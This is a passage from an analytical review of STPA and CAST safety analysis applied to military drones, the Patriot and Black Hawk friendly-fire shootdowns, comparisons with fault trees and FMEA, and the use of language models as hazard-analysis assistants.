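Stensrud and colleagues observed a five-day course for operators, with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Each trainee managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched what the drones found, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The control structure included both operators, the drones and their autonomous functions, and the instructor, who could intervene. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages and notes from debriefings. They concentrated on two sessions on 1 February 2024, and strong gusts interrupted one of them.

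They found coordination problems in all nine elements. One of the clearest was that operators were sometimes unsure whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, especially after the two had swapped roles. This delayed tasks and left people with different expectations. "Track that vehicle" could be a command from the person now in charge of the mission or advice from the person in charge a minute earlier. In a fire-support mission, mistaking an observation for an order could have much worse effects than a delay. Stensrud and colleagues proposed that the screen show more clearly who has authority over each task and that trainees practise the role changes.

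The system's alerts also caused problems. It announced each "new detection", which was useful until several drones were reporting at once and operators began to miss things or respond late. This complicates the earlier recommendation by Johnson and colleagues to alert an operator whenever a plan becomes urgent, because an alert that works for one plan may be missed among a dozen. Johnson and colleagues did allow for this in principle, since they ask how alerts should differ and advise analysts to repeat the STPA after each design change.

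The Norwegian study has an advantage over the others because real operators were flying real drones in bad weather. But the researchers chose STPA because they had already noticed many of the coordination problems, so the analysis organised these problems and connected them to possible remedies rather than predicting them. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the resulting constraints and training directly improved how well operators understood authority and anticipated what the drones would do, though they report no before-and-after measurements.

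### What a count of scenarios can tell a buyer

Someone choosing between these aircraft might be tempted to compare the number of scenarios:

| Study | System | Connection to weapons | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Missile defence network, with a fictional interceptor as the example | Launches interceptors | Two routes to a wrong "fire enable" in the example |
| Robertson | Concept for an uncrewed wingman | Fighter role | Safety and security requirements |
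| Johnson and colleagues | Abstract group of aircraft with one supervisor | No command to fire in the model | 130 scenarios, 65 recommendations, 64 questions |
| Kopeikin | Design study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft | No weapon release, as nothing flew | Causal factors missing from an earlier analysis |
| Pennington | Concept for a loyal wingman | Air combat mission | 290 scenarios and causal factors, 83 design considerations |
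| Stensrud and colleagues | Norwegian drone swarm in training | Fire support, with no weapon described aboard | Problems in all nine elements of coordination |

The totals don't measure how dangerous each system is. Pennington's 290 entries include causal factors, while Johnson and colleagues' 130 are scenarios, several of which contain more than one cause. One scenario in their late-approval example has five separate reasons, which another analyst could list as five scenarios, making the same design look worse. A higher total may also mean a more careful analysis.

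The individual scenarios are more informative. An engineer can check whether a track stays active when the operator deselects every criterion, or whether an operator can approve a plan long before an aircraft acts on it. If so, the engineer has a credible hazard and a reason to change the design, even if nobody knows how often it would cause harm. The studies are good evidence that STPA can produce such findings for armed systems and for the aircraft teams that may carry weapons.

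These analyses provide no evidence that STPA reduced accidents. Most of the aircraft were concepts that had never flown. The missile defence network was real, but inadvertent launches are so rare that many years without one would be weak evidence that the analysis helped. Even a fall in accidents might be due to better training, simpler missions or the other safety programmes running at the same time.

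According to Hobbs and colleagues, analysts applied STPA in 2015 to Have Raider, a US test programme for software that steers an aircraft back into formation with its leader. A collision-avoidance system recorded when it would have intervened but did not take control. A human safety pilot was mainly responsible for avoiding a collision. Flight-test records like these would let researchers compare the scenarios in an analysis with what nearly happened in the air.

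The Norwegian course would suit a similar test. Before the trainees arrived, one group could complete an STPA and another could analyse the same system with a different method, and both would seal their results. After the flights, independent reviewers could use the voice recordings and system messages to identify the coordination problems and count how many each group had predicted. They could also record the predicted problems that never occurred and the problems that neither group had foreseen. A few courses would probably produce enough missed alerts and confused orders for a useful comparison, without waiting for a serious accident.

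## Accident investigations: the friendly-fire cases of 1994 and 2003

After an accident, investigators can use CAST to trace the record of what people and machines did back through the control structure. Two published analyses use the theory behind CAST to explain friendly fire, in which a force attacks its own side. On 22 March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that their computer had classified as an incoming missile. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after looking at them and mistaking them for Iraqi helicopters.

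Friendly fire was a substantial cause of death in the 2003 war. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) attribute to it 6 of the 33 British deaths and 19 of the 139 American deaths during the main fighting, from 21 March to 30 April.

### How the Patriot crew came to fire

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the official account. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards the Ali Al Salem air base. A Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. Their equipment queried the object and received no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

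The battery's computer classified objects by their flight path and other features. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The electronic query was part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft answers a signal with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could query in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado did not answer in Mode 4, most likely because of a power supply failure. The cockpit did not necessarily display such failures, so the crew had no way of knowing. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, and they were set correctly.

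The computer counted the missing reply as one sign that the object was a missile, and the identity check did not correct this mistake because it also depended on the reply. The Ministry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile.

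### McCarthy's analysis, level by level

In a master's thesis supervised by Leveson, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) applied CAST to the shootdown, starting with the battery and the aircraft and working up through the organisations above them.

| Level | Inadequate control | What the people there believed or faced |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | No Mode 1 codes, no outside information on aircraft, and overly broad missile criteria | The crew believed they were firing at a missile and that Mode 4 would identify any friendly aircraft |
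| Tornado crew | The aircraft did not identify itself | They believed the IFF was working |
| RAF air wing | Ground crew checked only Mode 4, and nobody confirmed a reply in flight | They believed the ground check was enough and that pilots would hear about later faults |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | It let the battery operate with one means of identification, did not narrow the missile criteria, and gave too little training | Staff may have believed that IFF would be enough |
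| Land operations command | It did not give the batteries a full picture of air traffic | It exchanged liaison staff with the air command, but coordination was poor |
| Air operations command | Its approach procedures ignored the positions of Patriot batteries | It did not directly control the batteries |
| Combined headquarters | Its policies on IFF checks, missile criteria and air-ground coordination were incomplete | Staff believed the ground check was enough |

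The air wing's part in the accident shows how easily people can mistake a lack of reported problems for feedback. A British unit with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles regularly queried departing aircraft. It did not report the Tornado or log a fault, which could mean that the Tornado's IFF was still working. But McCarthy points out that the unit may not have queried the jet, may have overlooked the missing reply, or may have had faulty equipment. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission.

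The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft successfully complete a query and reply with a control authority after take-off. Under that rule, a missing reply would count as a fault. McCarthy also recommends that someone independent check the codes. Ground crew who test an aircraft with the codes they have just loaded can confirm that the equipment works, but not that the codes are correct.

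### What the missing data link took away

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by voice, through a neighbouring battery that had the proper links. Both the Ministry and McCarthy call this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct connection to headquarters, not that software chose its targets.

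According to McCarthy, a data link would normally have supported three separate protections:

| What the link would have carried | Effect of losing it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 codes | The battery could query aircraft only in Mode 4 | The crew could obtain the codes elsewhere and enter them by hand |
| Identifications from other radars and aircraft | The crew saw only what their own equipment detected | They could ask by voice, but probably not within a minute |
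| Missile criteria suited to Iraq | The computer kept the worldwide criteria | Headquarters could give instructions by voice for the crew to enter |

An analyst could have found this shared dependence before the war by tracing the sources of feedback, as with the patrol boat. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate protections would have understated the danger, as in the four-layer calculation.

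The three protections probably weren't equally valuable. McCarthy treats Mode 1 as a second check on Mode 4, and the inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode 1 either. Information from other radars and aircraft did not depend entirely on the Tornado's own equipment. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, even one without working IFF.

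McCarthy writes that leaving the battery without its link was "a conscious decision". The equipment was late, and someone let the battery operate without it to protect nearby troops from missiles. In STPA terms, this permission was a control action that was hazardous either way, because giving it endangered friendly aircraft and withholding it would have left the troops exposed. Headquarters might have reduced the conflict by letting the battery keep firing at ballistic missiles while tightening the conditions for self-defence, although that would have left the crew less protected from a real anti-radiation missile.

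The evidence for this decision is thinner than McCarthy's wording suggests. The Ministry describes the missing equipment but no decision by headquarters, and it says only that operating without the links "might have contributed" to the difficulty of getting the codes. McCarthy's only other source on the accident is a report by the US Defense Science Board (2005), and its published summary does not describe the decision either. Someone must have allowed the battery to operate, but it is unclear who did so or, as McCarthy acknowledges, whether they considered the risk to friendly aircraft.

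### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

McCarthy draws on figures from the Defense Science Board's study of Patriot's performance throughout the war. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) in a region with some 60 Patriot units.

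Three friendly-fire incidents involved Patriot missile batteries. In two of them, Patriots shot down a Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people in total. In the third, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircrew mistook for an enemy missile system.

The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1 by comparing aircraft sorties with ballistic missile engagements. McCarthy incorrectly describes it as a ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could produce several accidents. If each of 60 units had observed each of 41,000 flights once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. A system that fired by mistake once in a million observations would then have done so two or three times.

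The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It called for more operator oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a proper repair. In this case, people had received the feedback, but nobody with enough authority had acted on it.

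### Operators who mostly watch

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that increasing operator control is harder than it sounds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of its operators after the shootdowns.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after an operator authorises the launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is more traffic and objects are easier to confuse. According to the Ministry's account, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, but the account does not specify which mode they were using.

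An operator in automatic mode spends most of the time monitoring the computer. A US Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very poor at monitoring. They lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, get out of practice, and check less carefully when the system has worked well for a long time.

In STPA terms, operators have to rebuild their process models in that minute, partly from a display that shows the computer's own classification. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. Operators need to understand the system well enough to notice when it is wrong, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Hawley concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is effectively fully automatic, even if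 someone is sitting at the controls.

The loss of the F-18 shows how a new safeguard can create an unsafe control action. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18 instead.

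Making the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire because the system was in automatic mode, whereas in semi-automatic mode it would have been preparation. An STPA of the new procedure could have exposed this if the analyst had included the operating mode in the context table. Someone would also have had to tell the tactical director which mode each battery was in.

Afterwards, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile attack often leaves too little time to get that approval. The rule therefore effectively removed Patriot from the fight, though fortunately no more ballistic missiles arrived.

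Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. McCarthy lists a way to stop a launched missile among the safety constraints, but does not consider in the level-by-level analysis whether the operators could have saved the Tornado this way. They would have needed a sign that they had made a mistake. A change in the aircraft's flight path might have been one, but it is unclear whether they would have seen it in time.

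### When people made the identification

In the 1994 shootdown, people identified the targets by eye. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explains how the shootdown happened. In clear weather, two F-15 fighters entered the no-fly zone that the coalition maintained over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. They were there to check for hostile aircraft. Two Black Hawk helicopters carrying 26 people were already inside the zone, and the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was tracking and directing both flights.

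The lead pilot detected the helicopters on radar and queried their IFF without getting a consistent friendly reply. After flying past for a look and checking a book of aircraft pictures, he identified them as Hinds, a Russian type flown by Iraq. He asked the other pilot to confirm and heard "tally two", which he took as agreement. The second pilot later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Both pilots fired, killing everyone aboard.

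The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that made them look like Hinds. In training, the fighter pilots had seen few pictures of Army helicopters, and those were taken from the ground, not from a fighter's viewpoint. Test pilots who later repeated the pass for investigators could not identify the helicopters or see their American flags.

Other people could have corrected the mistake. One AWACS controller had spoken to the helicopter crews, but thought they were still near the edge of the zone. The helicopters' symbol had disappeared from the radar screens when they flew among mountains. By custom, this controller kept responsibility for helicopters after they entered the zone, so the controller for the zone did not know they were there. The rules required the jet pilots to report unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS, but they fired without waiting for approval. Unlike the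 Patriot crew, they had time to wait, because the slow helicopters posed little danger to the jets.

Higher up, the Army and Air Force had separate chains of command, and only the commander of the whole operation was in charge of both. Officials had exempted the helicopters from a rule that fighters must enter the zone first, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots. The two services' radios were incompatible in their usual settings. A post for coordinating between the services had lapsed after a reorganisation without being replaced.

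The commander believed coordination was working because of what he had seen. He often rode on the Black Hawks, and the AWACS crews seemed to follow those flights closely. He also flew F-16 fighters, and their briefings included the helicopters' schedules. He assumed every squadron received the schedules, but the F-16 squadron's leader had gone out of his way to get them, and the F-15 squadron's leader had not. The commander had regular feedback, but it came from unrepresentative flights and an unusually careful squadron.

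A person who makes the decision to fire therefore still needs reliable information. The F-15 pilots had been told repeatedly that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone, so when they briefly saw helicopters, they took them to be hostile. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and better information about surrounding aircraft. More control would have helped the Patriot crew mainly if they had also had that information.

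### Hindsight and missing comparisons

McCarthy presents CAST as an alternative to investigations that stop when they find an operator to blame. The RAF inquiry into the Tornado, however, listed eight contributory factors and, according to McCarthy, found no fault with the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who announced the published findings to Parliament, also said that the accident had no single cause.

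Most of McCarthy's findings match factors the inquiry had already listed. The CAST analysis shows more clearly which organisation could have acted on each one. It also adds useful proposals, such as the independent check of IFF codes and an investigation into why nobody had reported the Tornado's missing replies. This is good evidence that CAST can organise an accident's causes, but weak evidence that it can uncover causes a careful conventional inquiry would miss.

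The depth of a CAST analysis also depends on the available records. The Ministry of Defence writes its accident summaries after the full inquiry, as non-technical documents for non-specialists (*Military aircraft accident summary*). The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its summary, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. Leveson and colleagues had much more material on the Black Hawks, including two books and a government review of the official investigations.

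Even plentiful testimony cannot establish what people believed. The F-15 pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and their explanations changed significantly within a week. Process-model entries for people are therefore often informed guesses, particularly when they describe an entire headquarters.

Hindsight makes some guesses about causes look more certain than they are. A US Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case because it thought there had been enough evidence after launch to stop the missile. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. CAST offers some protection against such judgements because it requires investigators to ask what people knew at the time. But the investigators still know the outcome, which makes it easy to find a gap in control and treat it as a cause.

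Predictions made before an accident avoid this problem. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of automation in air defence. He recalls that after the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". He also says researchers can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when. The paper drew on research into people and automation, so its success is not evidence for STAMP, which came later.

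Neither analysis compares the unit involved with similar units that had no accident. Coalition forces deployed up to 62 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board reports that some had weak connections to their headquarters. If many of those units also lacked Mode 1 codes and used the same broad missile criteria, but never misclassified an aircraft, these gaps would explain less than McCarthy's analysis suggests. Even a complete comparison could not establish much, because only two aircraft were shot down. Records of units that misclassified a friendly aircraft but did not fire would be more informative.

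The Black Hawk flights provide a partial comparison. The operation had run for more than three years without an accident, despite incompatible radios and confusion over who was tracking the helicopters. On most flights, the helicopters stayed near the edge of the zone, and informal habits made up for the missing procedures. On 14 April they flew much deeper into it. Officers had held a safety meeting the week before because there had been so many close calls involving undisciplined flying.

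## Comparisons with other methods: does STPA find more?

Investigators of the friendly-fire cases already knew what had gone wrong, so a fairer test of a hazard analysis method is to compare what analysts find with different methods in a system that has not yet had an accident. Researchers have made several such comparisons, mostly between STPA and the two methods that safety engineers use most, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

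### How fault trees and FMEA proceed

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as the patrol boat firing while a fishing boat is in the danger zone, and writes underneath it the events that could cause it. The analyst joins these with "and" if all of them have to happen, or with "or" if any one is enough, and keeps breaking them down until only basic events remain. Finally, the analyst finds the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the unwanted one. One combination might be that the radar misses the fishing boat and the operator does not see it on the video.

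FMEA works in the other direction. The analyst lists the system's parts in a table and asks how each could fail, why, and what would follow. One row for the patrol boat might record that the radar antenna stops turning, which leaves the software with an outdated picture of the surrounding vessels. The analyst then scores how severe the effect would be, how often the failure might occur and how likely someone is to detect it, and combines the scores into a "risk priority number".

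An analyst using either method can still record a bad software rule or a misunderstanding between two people, so how much more STPA finds in practice has to be measured.

### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the three methods at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students, most with little experience of safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. After two hours of training on a method, the group had two hours to work out what the software must do to be safe, and combined its members' requirements into one list.

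| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement reported | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both fault trees (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021), and both differences were statistically significant. A p-value of 0.021 means that if the methods were equally effective, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 2 percent of such experiments. STPA also took significantly longer than either other method. The students rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA, but their ratings of how easy the three methods were to understand or use did not differ significantly.

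In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's study, students produced about 36 percent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took 23 percent more time, so their output per hour was slightly higher with STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless call STPA the least efficient method because they measured efficiency by time alone.

The result rests on nine lists, three for each method. The three averages in the table's first row add up to 100 percent, which suggests that the researchers pooled the lists and worked out each method's share of the total. They had no independent list of correct answers, and they don't report checking how many of the requirements were right or important. A method that prompted students to write the same requirement in several ways would have scored well. The types in the second row came partly from a classification in Leveson's own book, which may have favoured the method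 she designed. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA, but only weak evidence that the requirements are better.

### Comparisons on single systems

In most other comparisons, analysts apply STPA to one system and compare the results with those of another method. In 2014, Leveson and colleagues analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended aircraft safety assessment process that includes fault trees and FMEA. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, 2015) is similarly favourable, presenting STPA as able to find software errors, system design errors and unsafe interactions among a spacecraft's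 components.

The master's thesis *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Applied to the Operation of Fully Autonomous Vessels* gives more credit to the older methods. It analyses a ship's guidance controller with versions of FMEA and HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which analysts apply guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" to each part of a design. It then uses both methods to improve STPA. The guide words revealed additional unsafe control actions in how the ship's systems exchanged information. A fixed set of headings, such as communication, human factors and mechanical items, made the search for causes less dependent on brainstorming. The thesis concludes that the adapted version covered hazards that ordinary STPA hardly covered, which is a good reason for a weapons programme to use the methods together.

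Analysts also run into practical difficulties with STPA. Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, examined a robot designed to work with people and another that moves by itself. They stress the need for correct vocabulary, the differences between analysing a new system and an existing one, and the problem of building confidence in the results. The missile defence assessors also had to analyse a largely existing system.

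### Two safety plans for one flight test

A US Air Force test allows a closer comparison. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, studied plans to test software that flies an aircraft as a wingman. Two pilots would sit in the wingman, one to run the test and one to take over if necessary. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School had written a safety plan in the usual way, by listing test hazards, their causes and ways to prevent them. Montes, an Air Force major whose thesis Leveson supervised, wrote a second plan using STPA before reading the students' safety measures.

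| | Usual plan | STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes | 3 causes | 392 unsafe control actions |
| Corrective actions | 1 | 8 |
| Time to prepare | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |
| Length | 23 pages | 32 pages |

The contrast between 3 and 392 is misleading because one of the students' three causes, "aircrew error", could cover many of the unsafe control actions on Montes's list. The preventive procedures are a better comparison. The STPA plan had 46, and 28 of those were not in the students' plan.

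Some of the 28 address specific traps. A pilot setting how far below the leader the wingman should fly had to type one more digit than on similar displays in other aircraft. Leaving out the last digit would have cut a 600-foot separation to 60 feet, so Montes's plan required the pilot to read the number aloud. The lead pilot could request a formation by pressing a button but received no signal that the wingman had got the request, so Montes added a radio check. Both traps could have caused an accident without any part failing, and neither was among the hazards and causes the students listed.

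The students' plan had one safeguard that Montes's lacked, a rule that the aircraft stay at least 5,000 feet above the ground. Montes's STPA plan listed flying too close to terrain as a hazard, but its protection against that hazard was weaker. It set altitude limits only relative to sea level, although some of the routes were near mountains.

Montes spent six times as long as the students, and estimated that even under ideal conditions an STPA plan would take four times as long. With another 50 hours, the students might have noticed the missing digit too. However, they knew the aircraft better, because they had used its simulators and talked to its designers. Montes also surveyed test professionals about how useful the approach was. Practitioners at Edwards Air Force Base had already said that a draft became hard to follow when every procedure cited the unsafe control actions behind it,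 so Montes recommended keeping those references in a separate database.

### Fitting STPA into a risk matrix

The students' plan rated a mid-air collision as catastrophic but improbable. Montes's plan had no such rating, because STPA does not estimate probabilities. This is a practical problem in the US military, where programme managers have to present risks in a matrix.

The risk matrix in the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four columns for severity, from catastrophic to negligible. It has five rows for probability, from frequent to improbable, and a sixth for eliminated risks. Each cell has a code, such as "1A" for a risk that is catastrophic and frequent. An STPA analyst can usually choose the column, since every scenario leads to a loss, but STPA doesn't provide the probability needed to choose the row.

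For new technology, analysts using other methods may not know the probability of a failure either. For *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) interviewed 23 people involved in military risk management, including safety engineers, programme managers and contractors. They concluded that managers of programmes with experimental components had to make up failure estimates because no reliability data existed. Organisations working on the same programme could define "low probability" differently. Some interviewees described risk reviews as a formality, with briefings designed to "make the boss happy". Even when engineers calculate a probability, it can be badly wrong, as it was for the airliner batteries that malfunctioned in 2013.

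Gregorian and Yoo's solution, in a thesis that Leveson supervised, is to choose the row according to the protections against each scenario. A design change that makes the scenario less likely scores 3, a way to detect the problem and respond scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. The analyst adds up the kinds of protection present, counting each kind once. Here is how this might work for the hazard of the patrol boat firing with a bystander in the danger zone:

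| Protections | Score | Row in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Frequent |
| Operators train to look for bystanders | 1 | Probable |
| The software detects a bystander and withdraws permission to fire | 2 | Occasional |
| Shorter-range ammunition shrinks the danger zone | 3 | Occasional |
| Shorter-range ammunition and training | 4 | Remote |
| All three | 6 | Improbable |

Changing the design earns more points than relying on the operator, which is sensible. But a score of 6 means only that three kinds of protection exist. If jamming or fog defeats both the software and the operator, as in the four-layer example, the hazard still goes in the "improbable" row. Counting each kind only once also has an odd result, since one design change and a training course score 4 but two independent design changes score only 3.

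Gregorian and Yoo would prefer to use the score alone. They kept the probability labels to comply with the standard and because some organisations may be unwilling to give up probability. The compromise is risky for a weapon, because an official who sees "improbable" on a slide will probably take it as an estimate of how often the weapon will hit a bystander.

### What a longer list is worth

None of these comparisons used an armed autonomous system. The Air Force wingman was probably the closest, but none of its hazards involved a weapon. STPA's advantage seems greatest where software and people have to work together, so it may well carry over to armed systems. However, no system in these studies had to judge whether a person was a lawful target, and no comparison has shown that STPA is better than other methods at finding mistakes in that judgement.

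The studies also compare the lists that the methods produce, not accident rates. The extra digit in the wingman's display was a real danger, but a count of 392 gives little indication of how many other entries were real dangers.

The researchers often have a stake in STPA as well. Leveson took part in the brake and spacecraft studies and supervised the two military theses. One of the three people who tried out the Stuttgart experiment in advance was developing software for STPA. These ties may have favored STPA, since people tend to work harder with a method they know and believe in. Kopeikin's comparison of STPA-Teaming with an earlier STPA had a similar weakness, because it tested the researcher's own extension.

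Analysts using the same method may also disagree. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that five experienced engineers would build five different fault trees for the same system, because they would divide it up differently and draw on different experience. The paper gives no data for this, but it is plausible, and STPA leaves similar choices open, such as how many levels of control to draw. Such variation makes it hard to tell how many of the 28 new procedures in Montes's plan are due to STPA. If a second group of students using the usual method had added 15 procedures of their own, only some of the 28 could be credited to STPA.

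Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, provide some evidence of how much analysts vary. They built a tool that guides a large language model through STPA, and tried it with five models on a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions found per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model. Repeating the analysis with the same model usually changed the number only slightly. The tool made each model consider all four types of unsafe control action for every command in its own diagram, so differences between the diagrams may explain much of the variation. Human analysts may vary more or less than this, but the fourfold range is larger than the gap between any two methods in the Stuttgart experiment.

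Even measuring agreement is difficult. Tetteh and colleagues first compared the models' results by label and measured total disagreement, because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching items by shared words helped, but the measured agreement was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than with software that compares meanings. Anyone who reports that one method found hazards another missed also has to decide which entries are the same.

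The amount of work is easier to predict. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 commands. If each command can be unsafe in four ways, there are 80 unsafe control actions, and if each of those has four types of loss scenario, there are 320 scenarios. That is 16 scenarios per command, so doubling the number of commands doubles the work, although the paper warns of exponential growth. The context tables for each command grow much faster. Montes spent 40 hours finding and tabulating 392 unsafe control actions, or about six minutes each, which leaves little time to think about any one of them.

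### Language models as assistants

A language model can write a list of unsafe control actions in minutes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the handbook's example of an aircraft braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged the results:

| Judgement | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
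| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

The nearly perfect result for loss scenarios overstates how well the model did. The researchers included hazards from other systems in the instructions, and 22 of the 50 scenarios addressed those hazards. One described a satellite failing to collect scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The judges still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Excluding them, 27 of the 50 scenarios, or 54 percent, were useful. The model may also have seen the handbook during training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge.

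That lower figure is closer to other findings. Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found that an expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA on their own. Both models showed weaknesses, including a failure to build on their earlier answers, which is a serious fault in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

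These error rates may already be out of date, since newer models are much more capable. Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the STPA tool itself, to see whether they would find eight safeguards it needed, such as keeping a log of every request to a model. Two older OpenAI models together found three, while two Claude models, one of them much newer, found all eight. The researchers scored the analyses by searching for key phrases, which shows whether the models raised the right topics but not whether their analyses were sound.

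Analysts can also use language models to check a human-written analysis. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses in the handbook's examples, its output included a link that Leveson and Thomas had left out: exposing someone other than the patient to radiation could injure that person. The output also included other links that weren't in the handbook, and an engineer would have to review each one.

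Even a good draft from a model could make the final analysis worse. Siddique argues that engineers who start from a model's list will spend most of their time checking it, and will come to see the system as the list describes it. They may also doubt a hazard they have thought of themselves because it is not on the list, and managers may allow less time once they see how quickly the draft appeared. For the patrol boat, a model might produce 300 reasonable scenarios about radar, jamming and late commands, and an engineer who spent a week correcting them might never think of hostages below deck. Research on how people use automation in other fields supports this theory, but Siddique does not test it on safety engineers. One remedy that takes little extra effort is for the engineers to complete their own analysis before asking the model what they have missed.

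## Controllers that learn or adapt

An analyst can ask the programmers of ordinary software why it might give an unsafe command, and they can point to the variables in its process model and the rules in its control algorithm. Nobody writes such rules for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Its engineers know what data went in and can record what comes out, but they can rarely use those numbers to explain the output.

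*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) includes an example of the kind of causal explanation an analyst loses when the controller is learned. An autonomous aircraft with little fuel left breaks off its landing. Its software had no crosswind measurement for the landing site, so it estimated the wind from how far the aircraft was slipping sideways at altitude. The estimate was too high, and a rule required the software to abort immediately in a strong crosswind, whatever the fuel level. An engineer could fix this by adding a wind measurement or changing the rule.

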